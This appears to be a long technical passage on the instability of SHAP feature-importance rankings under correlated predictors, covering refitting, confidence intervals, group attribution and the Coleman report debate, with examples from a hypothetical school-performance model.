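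In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino simulated how much correlation between predictors harms importance rankings. They created two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 predictors. The predictors were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and applied SHAP and three other explanation methods to each. They ran the simulation 500 times and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking of the true weights, using a rank correlation for the top ten predictors, where 1 means the same order.

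Agreement was close to 1 when predictors were independent, but when they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Predictors with one of the three largest true weights often fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while predictors with little or no weight moved up. The 0.3 to 0.8 range covers all four explanation methods, not just SHAP.

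Marginal SHAP values describe the fitted model, and SHAP was not designed to recover the weights that generated the data. If a random forest uses one predictor as a stand-in for another, a SHAP chart that credits the stand-in describes the forest correctly but disagrees with the true weights. Low agreement with those weights therefore combines the model's failure to find the true formula with the explanation's failure to describe the model. Even with a perfect model, the marginal ranking would match the order of the weights only if all predictors varied equally, and conditional values would differ from the weights by design. Cickovic and Serafino treat conditional SHAP as a separate method that is hard to scale, so their results probably concern the usual software defaults.

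The true ranking of predictors in the same data can depend on how importance is defined. Suppose three predictors each have a standard deviation of 1. Composition and resources each have a true weight of 10 points and correlate at 0.8, while teaching time has a weight of 8 points and is independent of both.

| Definition of importance | Composition | Resources | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight | 100 | 100 | 64 |
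| Explained variance lost without the variable | 36 | 36 | 64 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 180 | 180 | 64 |

Teaching time ranks last under the first and third definitions and first under the second. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the choice of definition depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what each variable adds should discount overlapping ones, while someone who wants useful predictors should not. Published benchmarks also differ on whether to discount overlap. Hooker and Mentch's true ranking ties the correlated pair with three other predictors of equal weight. Borgonovo and colleagues reused the formula but defined importance as unique information, which gave each variable in the pair about a fifth of the importance of each of those three.

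The simulation by Cickovic and Serafino is still a fair warning for readers of these charts, who usually want to know what drives the outcome. In the simulation, the answer was simple and known in advance, so the ranking could be checked against it. With real data, an analyst doesn't know the true weights and can't tell a poor ranking from a good one by looking at it. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related variables and reporting importance for each group, though they note that defining the groups can become a research task in itself when many variables are correlated.

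### Kumar and colleagues' critique and the replies

Because each value function has serious problems, Kumar and colleagues call the choice between them a "catch-22". They conclude that Shapley values are not a general way to measure importance and should be used only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen and colleagues, proposes matching the function to the purpose, partly in reply to criticism of the method. This is a good reply to the claim that the method is incoherent. It helps less with extrapolation, because an analyst who wants to be true to the model still gets values that depend on guesswork, and it does not settle how many copies of a variable to list. Taufiq and colleagues' restricted function reduces the extrapolation problem, but in their simulation it ranked the unused variable first in 4% of cases, compared with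 none for the marginal function.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the Shapley formula itself. If a model multiplies several independent predictors that each average zero, every predictor gets an equal share of the prediction, however extreme its own value. SHAP does this on a small scale in the ministry's model when it evenly splits the six points from the interaction between composition and resources. The equal split is defensible, since neither variable produces the six points without the other, but it doesn't show which of the two would be worth changing. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models in which a relevant variable gets a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets credit. The paper counts a variable as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of variables whose values fix the prediction, which is a stricter test than most users of SHAP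 have in mind.

Kumar and colleagues' last objection is about how people use the charts. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. In another study, of a company's data science team, managers judged a model useful because its top-ranked variables matched their intuitions. Education officials who expect family background to matter most may accept a chart that ranks it first just as readily, without asking how many questionnaire items went into the chart or which value function produced it.

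## Refitting the model to see whether the ranking holds

Most of the tests so far use one fitted model. Another model trained on the same schools may predict just as well but rank the predictors differently. An analyst can find this out only by fitting several models and comparing their charts.

### Two models that the data can barely separate

Suppose school composition and school resources correlate at 0.8, and students' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. In truth, scores rise by 30 points for each unit of composition and do not depend on resources. Model A has the true formula, 30*C*. Model B spreads the weight over both predictors, 15*C* + 15*R*. The two predictions for a school differ by 15(*C* − *R*), which is usually small because composition and resources tend to be close together. The average squared difference is

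$$15^2 \times 2\,(1 - 0.8) = 90$$

The variance of the scores is 10,000. Model A explains 900 of it (*R*² = 0.090), and model B explains 90 less (*R*² = 0.081). If the two predictors were independent, model B would explain 450 less, half of what model A explains.

A gap of 0.009 is easy to miss with a small test set. Suppose schools' average scores vary around model A's predictions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the analyst tests both models on 30 schools. Model B will have the smaller error in about one test out of five, yet the two models give very different charts.

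| Mean absolute SHAP value | School composition | School resources |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, marginal | 23.9 | 0 |
| Model B, marginal | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Model A, conditional | 17.3 | 9.6 |
| Model B, conditional | 13.2 | 13.2 |

In the earlier example, where composition and resources were perfectly correlated, these two formulas had identical conditional values. With a correlation of 0.8, the values are close but not identical, because the models' average predictions differ slightly. These averages are −30 and −27 for schools one unit below average on composition, and −24 and −27 for schools one unit below average on resources. The conditional charts therefore still differ on whether composition leads resources or ties with it.

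A Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. Whether the ranking holds across the set depends on the tolerance. Model B is the most accurate linear model that gives resources as much weight as composition, so a tolerance of 0.01 in *R*² includes some models that rank resources first, while a tolerance of 0.005 includes none. With a tolerance of 0.01, the coefficient on resources can be anywhere from about −17 to +17.

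### How far equally accurate models disagree

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that used SHAP or LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around one case. In 42.5% of them, the researchers treated an explanation of the model as a fact about the data, for instance by reading a SHAP ranking of smartphone features as a ranking of customer preferences. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies that it was more than half among the rest.

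To find out how often such readings would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows from known formulas. They varied the number of predictors, the correlation between them, and the number of curved terms and interactions. For each dataset, they searched several model types, kept the most accurate model and compared its SHAP ranking with that of the true formula. This is a fairer benchmark than the true weights that Cickovic and Serafino used.

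The rankings agreed well on average, but in the worst datasets the rank correlation fell to about 0.5. Wang and colleagues identify correlation between predictors as the main data-related cause. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how often a SHAP value moved in the same direction as the true outcome when a predictor changed. Each extra 5 percentage points of test accuracy raised that score by about 0.10, but bad cases occurred even at high accuracy.

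They then took the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy. A predictor's rank typically varied by about a tenth of the number of predictors, or two places out of twenty. Some predictors moved much further. In one dataset with 20 predictors, one predictor ranked 1st in one model and 11th in another. Three points is a wide tolerance, so some of this variation may come from models that were less accurate.

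Disagreement between the models' SHAP rankings was a useful warning sign that a ranking might be wrong. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues averaged the rank correlations between the ten models' SHAP rankings. Across datasets, this average had a correlation of 0.792 with how closely the ranking matched the truth, which leaves more than a third of the variation between datasets unexplained. Its correlation with getting the directions right was only 0.326. Agreement between the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.088 with the accuracy of the ranking, so an analyst who checks only that two models give students similar predictions learns almost nothing about how accurate the SHAP ranking is.

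### When the order of two predictors is a coin toss

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and checked by computer, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally accurate models put two predictors in opposite orders. A faithful ranking follows the order of the bars in each model's chart, a stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking places one predictor above the other in every pair. If composition has the longer bar in one model and resources in another, a single ranking for both models must contradict one model's chart or call the predictors tied.

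The theorem assumes that such opposite models exist. To show that they do, Caraker and colleagues assume that the two predictors are interchangeable in the process that generated the data, and that the training method has no built-in preference for either. Either predictor is then equally likely to rank higher. This step also requires that the bars cannot tie exactly, which they support with an argument they call informal. Few school variables are interchangeable. The mother's and father's occupational scores may come close, but composition and resources probably do not.

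The simulations show how quickly the order of two predictors stops being random when their true effects differ. The table gives the percentage of comparisons between refitted models in which the two predictors swapped order.

| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.1 | By 0.2 | By 0.5 | By 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 52 | 44 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
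| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 27 |

The exact thresholds are doubtful, because another experiment in the same paper, also with a correlation of 0.90, produced no swaps at a difference of 0.2. Still, predictors plausibly swap ranks only when they are highly correlated and have similar effects. In a medical dataset with 569 cases and 30 predictors, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

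Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. They regard this as a lower bound because their survey had little power to detect instability. However, the 68% may overstate the effect of the random seed alone, though an analyst who draws a new test set would still see the swaps. In their experiments, a new seed normally also changed the split between training and test data, so some swaps came from computing SHAP values on different cases. In the medical dataset, 37% of all pairs were unstable when the split changed with the seed, and 23% when the test cases stayed fixed.

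### Model type and missing answers in nine PISA systems

Liu and colleagues provide the closest evidence for education data. They used PISA 2022 science scores for 78,685 students in Australia, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Ireland, Korea, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom. They randomly split the schools in each education system into training and test groups 20 times, keeping each school's students together. For each split, they fitted a neural network and an XGBoost model to the same data and compared the two SHAP rankings.

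The average rank correlation across the 35 candidate variables was 0.824, with averages for individual systems from 0.757 to 0.885. Liu and colleagues measure the overlap between the two top tens as the number of shared variables divided by the number that appear in either list. This overlap averaged 0.716, which means that the lists typically share about eight of their ten variables, and ranged from 0.609 to 0.841 by system. They describe the agreement as substantial but incomplete.

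The neural network and XGBoost were about equally accurate in Poland (*R*² of 0.462 and 0.463), but the neural network was more accurate in Belgium (0.565 and 0.515). The researchers also used different explainers for the two models, which may account for some of the disagreement. But both models received the same 35 variables, already chosen for their correlation with science scores, and the same filled-in answers, so they had more in common than the models of two analysts working separately would.

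The treatment of missing answers had a large effect even before any model was fitted. Liu and colleagues first filled each gap using the five most similar students, then using the median or the most common answer. The two resulting lists of 35 variables had an average overlap of 0.504, or about 23 variables in common. With the first method, eight variables made the list in every split of all nine systems. Only four still did so after the researchers changed the method and also tried leaving out the quarter of students with the most missing answers. Those students scored 55 points lower on average, so dropping them changes the population as well as the data quality.

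Refitting the neural network with the simpler method of filling in missing data lowered its *R*² in four systems and raised it in five, and changed the sizes and ranks of the SHAP values. Accuracy therefore gave no consistent reason to prefer either method. A study that tries several model types on a single filled-in dataset may miss one of the larger sources of instability.

### A procedure for refitting

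Refits can vary in the training, the schools, the type of model and the preparation of the data. The ministry's analyst can work through these in order:

1. Before computing any SHAP values, decide how much accuracy a model may lose and still count as equally good. The typical variation in *R*² between test splits is a reasonable guide. Compare the models on whole schools left out of training, over many splits.
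2. Refit the chosen model with about 20 random seeds on the same data. This tests only the randomness in training. Boosted trees that use every row and column at each step can give the same chart every time, so an unchanged ranking may mean nothing.
3. Draw schools at random with replacement, as many as in the original sample, and refit. Repeat this at least 100 times. If the same school is drawn twice, both copies must go into the training data or both into the test data, or the test will include schools the model has already seen.
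4. Fit other types of model, such as a random forest, an elastic net and a neural network, and keep those within the tolerance. Use the same value function, background sample and students for all of them.
5. Repeat the work with another way of filling in missing answers, and with another rule for choosing variables if the study used one.

Resampling the schools can reveal instability that changing the random seed cannot. Suppose the true coefficients are 18 for composition and 12 for resources, the two predictors correlate at 0.8, and the averages of 150 schools vary by 30 points around the true formula. Linear regression has no random seed, so every refit on the same data gives the same ranking. But in about one in five samples of 150 schools, the regression would rank resources first. Liu and colleagues' 20 splits capture part of this variation, though any two training sets share about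 four-fifths of their schools.

Rank correlation and top-ten overlap are useful summaries, but they can miss the change that matters most. With 20 predictors, swapping the first and second leaves the rank correlation at 0.998 and the top ten unchanged. Even if the top predictor fell to 11th and the next ten each moved up one place, the rank correlation would still be 0.92. For pairs the minister's office cares about, such as composition and family background, the analyst should count in how many refits each one ranks higher.

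The published chart can show the median and range of each predictor's bar over the refits. Two predictors can sensibly be called tied if neither leads the other in at least 95% of refits, although 95% is only a convention. A report might state, "School composition ranked first in all 160 refits. Parental occupation and home possessions changed places in a third of them, and we treat them as tied." It should also give the number of refits of each kind, since 100 changes of seed could otherwise hide the effect of three changes of model type.

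### What averaging over models can do

Caraker and colleagues recommend fitting at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging each predictor's mean absolute SHAP values. The deployed model does not change. In their simulations with groups of five correlated predictors, the rate of swaps within a group fell from 16–19% with single models to 3–4% with averages of 25. Interchangeable predictors get nearly equal bars, which the analyst can report as a tie.

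The number of models needed depends on how close the two predictors are. If Δ is the average difference between their bars and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model, keeping the risk of a wrong order to 5% takes about

$$M = 2.71 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For the two size measurements in the medical data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so *M* is about 120. The swap rate for that pair was 45% with single models and still 30% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report that it reached zero with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, and averaging all of them can give only one ranking.

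They also propose a test for ties that divides the average difference between two bars by its standard error across the models. A result below 1.96 counts as a tie. But the standard error shrinks as the analyst fits more models, so with enough of them almost any pair will count as different. The test shows whether the training method gives one predictor a longer bar on average for these schools. It is weak evidence about whether another sample of schools would give the same order, unless each model is also fitted to its own resample of schools.

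Averaging can also move a chart away from the true formula. The average of models A and B has marginal bars of 17.9 for composition and 6.0 for resources, but the true formula's are 23.9 and 0. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, averaging over ten models improved the directions of SHAP values but did not remove the bad cases. The average shows what this kind of training tends to produce. To explain a prediction from a model it uses, the ministry needs that model's own SHAP values, with a note about any ties.

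### Confidence intervals for the bars

The range over the refits is not a confidence interval. A method for 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, so an analyst who wants one first has to define the true value.

One option is to estimate the bar that a particular fitted model would have if it were computed for every student in the country. The only uncertainty then comes from sampling. For model A and 150 schools, the bar of 23.9 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Treating the 6,300 students as independent would give 0.2, which is much too small because all students in a school have the same school composition. Even an interval based on the correct standard error takes the model as given, so it doesn't account for the chance that another model would have had a different bar.

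*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* has a more ambitious target, the mean absolute marginal SHAP value of the true regression function, the function that gives the average outcome for every combination of predictors. Computing the bar from a fitted model and adding a standard error does not give a valid interval for this target, because the model's errors bias the bar and flexible models do not learn fast enough for the bias to become negligible as the sample grows. The paper adds correction terms for the bias. It also replaces the absolute value with a smooth curve, because the usual theory fails at its sharp corner at zero.

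The corrected intervals require a limit on how much more common a combination of predictor values can be among the filled-in rows than in the real population. Correlated predictors can easily violate this condition. When composition and resources correlate at 0.8, a school at −1 on composition and +1 on resources is 33 times as common among the filled-in rows as in the population. At −2 and +2, the ratio is about five million. For two normally distributed predictors, the condition fails once the correlation reaches 0.5. Survey indices are bounded, so the ratio cannot grow indefinitely, but the interval may still depend heavily on a few unusual schools.

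Gnasso studied intervals for a conditional measure that applies the Shapley formula to the share of variation in a model's predictions that each group of predictors accounts for. Its values therefore differ from those in an ordinary SHAP chart. With independent predictors and 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulated samples. When two predictors had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for those two contained it in only 73% and 68% of samples. In a further simulation with the same correlation, more data made the problem worse.

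| Cases | Intervals containing the true value, correlated predictor | Same, independent predictor | Average standard error, correlated predictor | Actual spread of its estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76% | 98% | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 98% | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 46% | 92% | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The estimates were right on average, but as the sample grew, the calculated standard error kept shrinking while the estimates varied almost as much as before. Gnasso explains that the method needs an estimate of how each predictor is distributed given the others. The standard error is calculated as if errors in that estimate were negligible, which is not true when one predictor almost determines another. The simulations used a known prediction formula, so the intervals failed even without uncertainty about the model. A larger survey would therefore produce narrower but less reliable intervals.

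When predictors have correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso advises reporting their importance as a group or taking the standard error from resampled data. An analyst can also use resampling to check any standard error formula. If the importance estimates vary much more between resampled sets of schools than the standard error implies, the interval is too narrow.

Even if a resampled interval for a mean absolute SHAP value excludes zero, that is not evidence that the predictor matters. Mean absolute SHAP values cannot be negative, so random errors in a coefficient always lengthen the bar of a predictor that has no role. With 150 schools and the scatter assumed above, a linear regression estimates the coefficient on resources with a standard error of about 4 points. Even if the true coefficient is zero, the bar will be 2.6 points long on average.

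### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

Refitting reveals only the errors that differ between refits. Suppose composition and resources each add 15 points per unit and correlate at 0.8. The survey measures composition well, but it measures resources through principals' answers, and half of the variation in those answers is noise. The best possible prediction from the measured data then has coefficients of 23.8 on composition and 5.6 on resources. The marginal SHAP bars are 19.0 and 4.5, although they should be equal.

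Every good model will come close to this result, whatever its type or seed, and the agreement will improve as the number of schools grows. Composition gets the extra credit because it is a less noisy indicator of a school's true resources than the principal's answers. This problem did not arise in the simulated datasets where agreement between models was a good warning sign, because those datasets included every predictor that affected the outcome, measured without error.

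Other mistakes can remain after refitting in the same way. If every version of the model includes six measures of family background and one of resources, the credit for family background will be split among the six each time. The rankings can also agree because every version fills missing answers with the median or omits the same important variable, or because all the models learn from the same plausible values.

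Correcting such errors requires different data. In the example, the analyst could replace the principals' answers with the ministry's staffing and spending records, refit the models and see whether the bar for resources grows. If it does, the earlier refits agreed because they all used the same poor measure of resources.

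## Dividing credit between family background and schools as groups

Models A and B from the refitting example divide credit differently between school composition and school resources, but the combined credit is nearly the same. Adding each school's two SHAP values and then averaging the absolute totals across schools gives 23.9 points for model A and 22.7 for model B. These totals have to be close because the models make similar predictions and have no other predictors. Group attribution therefore removes much of the arbitrariness in how a model divides weight among the predictors in a group.

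Adding the bar lengths would give too large a total, because in some schools the two values have opposite signs and partly cancel. For Model A's conditional bars, 17.3 and 9.6, the sum would be 26.9.

Credit can still move between groups. Suppose scores rise by 20 points per unit of family background and 30 per unit of composition, the two correlate at 0.5, and scores have a standard deviation of 100. A model that gives each predictor a slope of 25 loses only 0.0025 in *R*², less than a third of the gap between models A and B, but its marginal bars are 20 and 20 instead of 16 and 24. Putting both predictors in one group would give nearly the same total under either set of slopes (34.8 and 34.5), but it would hide the comparison between families and schools that the minister's office asked for.

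### Three ways to credit a group

An analyst can add up the SHAP values of the predictors in each group, treat each group as one player from the start, or use a method that keeps each group intact and also divides its credit among its members. These approaches can give different results.

In an invented linear model, the prediction rises by 6 points per unit of parental occupation, 6 per unit of home possessions and 24 per unit of school composition. The three predictors are normally distributed, with pairwise correlations of 0.5. A student one unit below average on each has a prediction 36 points below average. With the conditional value function, knowing only the student's occupation value lowers the expected prediction by 21 points, 6 directly and 15 because the other two predictors are then expected to be half a unit below average. Knowing only possessions also lowers it by 21 points,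 and knowing only composition lowers it by 30. Knowing both family measures lowers it by 28 points, and knowing composition and either family measure lowers it by 34.

| Order of arrival | Parental occupation | Home possessions | School composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, possessions, composition | −21 | −7 | −8 |
| Occupation, composition, possessions | −21 | −2 | −13 |
| Possessions, occupation, composition | −7 | −21 | −8 |
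| Possessions, composition, occupation | −2 | −21 | −13 |
| Composition, occupation, possessions | −4 | −2 | −30 |
| Composition, possessions, occupation | −2 | −4 | −30 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−9.5** | **−9.5** | **−17** |

Adding the two family values gives −19 for family background against −17 for composition, so family background leads.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) instead applies the Shapley formula to the groups. With two groups there are two orders. If the family group is added first, it gets −28 and composition gets −8. If composition is added first, it gets −30 and the family group gets −6. The averages are −17 for family background and −19 for composition, which reverses the ranking from summing the values of single features. That sum favours the group with more members, because one of them is more likely to be added early and get the credit for shared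 information. Composition comes first in only a third of the orders in the table, but in half of the group orders.

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, also shows how credit divides inside each group. As *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) explains, it averages only over orders in which the members of a group stay together. That rules out the two rows of the table where composition arrives between occupation and possessions. Over the remaining four, occupation and possessions each get −8.5 and composition gets −19, so the members' shares add up to the group's own Shapley value. For predictor *i* in group $G_k$, the general formula is

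$$\text{Owen}_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(g_k-|T|-1)!}{g_k!}\,\bigl[v(G_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(G_R\cup T)\bigr]$$

Here *m* is the number of groups and $g_k$ the size of *i*'s own group. *R* runs over sets of other groups, $G_R$ holds all their predictors, and *T* runs over sets of other members of $G_k$. The first fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in *R* arrive before $G_k$. The second is the probability that exactly the members in *T* arrive before *i* within the group. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such rules for explaining models, describes this as giving credit to groups first and then to members, and warns that the results can differ substantially from ordinary Shapley values.

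Analysts still have to choose a value function after grouping the predictors. In this linear model, all three methods give −12 for family background and −24 for composition under the marginal function.

### When adding up is good enough

Jullum and colleagues prove that summed values and group values agree if the groups are independent of each other and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. They then simulated cases that violate these conditions, using ten predictors in either three or five groups. In linear models, the gap between the two methods grew as the correlation between predictors rose, and it was wider with three groups than with five. The gap stayed small when the correlation was 0.87 within groups but low between them. Family background and school composition don't meet the independence condition, because the correlation between them is 0.5.

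With the marginal value function, correlation between groups does not cause a difference between adding up individual SHAP values and calculating group values directly. Neither does an interaction between two predictors, since both methods give half of it to each side. The methods differ only if the model contains an interaction of three or more predictors that is spread unevenly over the groups. If two family variables and one school variable interact, adding up gives family background two-thirds of the interaction, while a group calculation gives it half. An analyst who has marginal values from the tree explainer can therefore usually add them up without much error. With conditional values, it is better to calculate the group values directly.

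Computing values directly for groups also takes less computation. Fifty predictors in five groups require evaluating 32 sets instead of about a quadrillion, and shapr can compute conditional values for groups. In Python, shap's partition explainer computes Owen values for a tree of nested groups. Unless the analyst supplies a tree, the software builds one from the correlations, so whether school composition is grouped with family background depends on the clustering algorithm.

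### Where to file school composition

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping predictors either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard for grouping and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can help. For school data, using several groupings is close to essential, because school composition could belong with either family background or schools.

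School composition can be grouped with family background because it is an average of students' family backgrounds, and spending on teachers and buildings does not provide it. It can also be grouped with schools, because two students from identical families can attend schools with very different intakes, and admission rules and catchment areas are part of education policy. In the clustering example from the overlap check, composition correlates more strongly with the family variables, but correlations only measure how closely variables move together, so they do not settle which group it belongs in.

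The ministry's hypothetical model shows how much this matters. The table gives mean absolute totals, calculated using marginal SHAP values and the correlations from the earlier sections.

| Place of school composition | Family group | School group |
|---|---|---|
| With school resources | 16 | 23 |
| With family background | 35 | 4 |

Schools get clearly more credit than families when composition is grouped with the school variables, but families get about nine times as much as schools when it is grouped with the family variables. The model, the students and the SHAP values are the same in both rows. An analyst who prints only one row is choosing whether to count composition as part of the school, and readers will probably mistake that choice for a finding. The analyst should print both rows or make composition its own group, which gives 16 for family background, 24 for composition and 4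 for resources.

### The quarrel over the Coleman report

Education researchers were arguing about how to divide credit between families and schools long before SHAP. *Equality of Educational Opportunity* (Coleman, Campbell et al., 1966), usually known as the Coleman report, was a national survey published by the US Office of Education. It found that average resources differed less between schools than expected and that their impact was modest compared with that of family background. According to Gamoran and Long (2006), most people had expected it to show that poor and minority children did badly because their schools lacked resources. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset summarized how people understood the findings as "Schools make no difference; families make the difference" (quoted in Gamoran and Long, 2006).

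The report measured a factor's strength by the share of variance in test scores that it explained, *R*². It entered family background into the regression first, so school variables got credit only for the remaining variance. In *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement*, Bowles and Levin (1968) objected that this technique was inappropriate when the predictors depend on one another. They also argued that the survey measured school resources poorly and did not control adequately for social background. Poor measurement of resources tends to understate the role of schools, while weak controls tend to overstate it.

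It also mattered then whether student composition was grouped with family background or with schools. According to Bowles and Levin, the report concluded that a student's peers affected achievement more than any other school influence did. It thus counted the student body as part of the school, and a reader who counted only spending and facilities would have concluded that schools had very little effect. *Family background and school effects on student achievement* (2011), a later analysis of the same data that models students within schools, concluded that schools meaningfully affect how equally outcomes are distributed.

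### Unique and common variance

The order in which groups of variables enter a regression can change how much credit each group gets. Suppose family variables alone explain 0.30 of the variance in scores, school variables alone explain 0.20, and both together explain 0.32. If family variables enter first, school variables add 0.02. If school variables enter first, they explain 0.20 and family variables add 0.12. School variables therefore account for 6% or 63% of the explained variance, depending on the order, though the final regression is the same.

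Alexander Mood, who had contributed to the Coleman report, and George Mayeske, whose own study the Office of Education published in 1969, stopped trying to give all the variance to one side or the other. Their approach, commonality analysis, separates what each block explains alone from what the two explain in common:

- unique to families: 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12
- unique to schools: 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02
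- common to both: 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.32 = 0.18

In this case, more than half of the explained variance is common to family background and schools. A regression cannot show whether this common part reflects families, schools or the way families sort into schools.

A small unique share can still go with a sizeable difference in scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and the unique share of schools is 0.02, a difference of one standard deviation in the part of school quality that family background does not predict goes with a difference of about 14 points. By the OECD's figures, that is well over half of what a 15-year-old typically learns in a year.

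"Common variance" can be negative, although the name suggests a quantity that families and schools jointly produce. Cain and Watts show how with a numerical example in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*. Achievement rises by 1 point per unit of school quality and by 2 per unit of a student's background, plus random noise with a variance of 1. They keep these effects fixed and change only which communities get the good schools. The Shapley column below applies the averaging rule described in the next part to their figures.

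| Correlation of school quality with background | Variance of achievement | Schools alone | Schools entered last | Shapley share of schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (good schools in better-off places) | 8 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0 (schools placed at random) | 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 (good schools in poorer places) | 4 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the unique shares are 0.19 for schools and 0.75 for background, but together they explain only 0.75, so the common part is −0.19. Good schools and poor backgrounds offset each other, so each looks weaker when the regression leaves out the other.

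A unit of school quality adds one point in every row. Moving good schools to poorer places halves the variance of achievement, yet the Shapley share of schools falls from 0.30 to 0.09. In a country whose funding formula favours poor intakes, the share for school resources is likely to be low partly because of the formula. Cain and Watts warned that such measures risk "declaring a policy feeble simply because historically it was not vigorously applied". They thought neither side in the dispute over the order of entry had a theory that justified the dispute, and they recommended reporting regression coefficients in units that suit the decision.

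### Averaging over orders of entry

If no order is right, an analyst can average over all of them. In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed computing the gain in *R*² when a predictor enters the regression, for every possible order, and taking the mean. The statistician William Kruskal argued for averaging over orderings in 1987. Economists later used the same idea to divide income inequality among its sources, and Osnat Israeli applied it to *R*² in 2007. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the formula, which is the SHAP formula with *R*² as the value function:

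$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u \subseteq D\setminus\{j\}} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\bigl(R^2_{u\cup\{j\}} - R^2_u\bigr)$$

Here *D* is the set of all *d* predictors, or of all *d* blocks. $R^2_u$ is the share of variance that a regression on the set *u* explains. (Art Owen, the co-author here, is not the Owen of the Owen value.)

In the invented example, schools get (0.02 + 0.20)/2 = 0.11 and families get (0.12 + 0.30)/2 = 0.21. With two blocks, the rule always gives each its unique share plus half of the common part.

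The rule does not determine whether composition belongs in the family block or the school block. Suppose composition and resources together explain the 0.20 for schools, resources alone explain 0.03, and families with composition explain 0.315, to which resources add 0.005. Moving composition to the family block then lowers the schools' share from 0.11 to (0.03 + 0.005)/2, or about 0.02. That is about a twentieth of the explained variance instead of a third.

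Two blocks need three fitted models, one for each block and one for both, and three blocks need seven. The models can be linear regressions or tree ensembles. The analyst should measure *R*² on whole schools left out of training and repeat the calculation over many splits. Adding a block can lower *R*² on the held-out schools, so a block that contributes little may have a negative unique share.

### How these shares differ from SHAP values

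*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) contrasts two procedures that use the Shapley formula. One retrains the model on every subset of predictors and divides the accuracy, measured by *R*², among the predictors. The other, SHAP, keeps one trained model, divides each prediction among the predictors, and then averages over cases. Unlike a SHAP value, a share of *R*² describes how well predictors account for students' actual scores, has no sign, and cannot explain an individual student's prediction.

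Mean absolute SHAP values and shares of variance are also on different scales. If two independent predictors have coefficients of 20 and 10 and vary equally, their mean absolute SHAP values are 16 and 8, a ratio of two to one, but their contributions to the variance are 400 and 100, a ratio of four to one. A study can therefore compare the order of its SHAP values with the order of variance shares in older work, but not the proportions.

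Correlation also affects marginal SHAP values and shares of *R*² differently. Model A uses only composition, so its marginal SHAP values for resources are zero. But resources receive 32% of the explained variance, half the square of the 0.8 correlation, as in the SAGE example. In this respect, shares of *R*² resemble conditional SHAP values. The measure that Gnasso studies lies between the two procedures.

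### Does averaging deal with correlation?

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley shares do not remove the effect of correlation between predictors. They start from a simpler measure called LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which is the loss of accuracy when a predictor is dropped from the full model. A predictor's Shapley share is a weighted average of such losses over all submodels. Each loss depends on the correlations between predictors, so the average does too.

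Their extreme cases, which use perfect copies of a predictor, show the same dilution and the same credit for unused predictors that conditional SHAP values show. They also question why a predictor's performance in small models that predict badly should matter. In the invented case, 0.11 is the average of two different gains, one of which comes from a comparison that leaves out family background. Their earlier *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) states that Shapley values "succumb to correlation bias".

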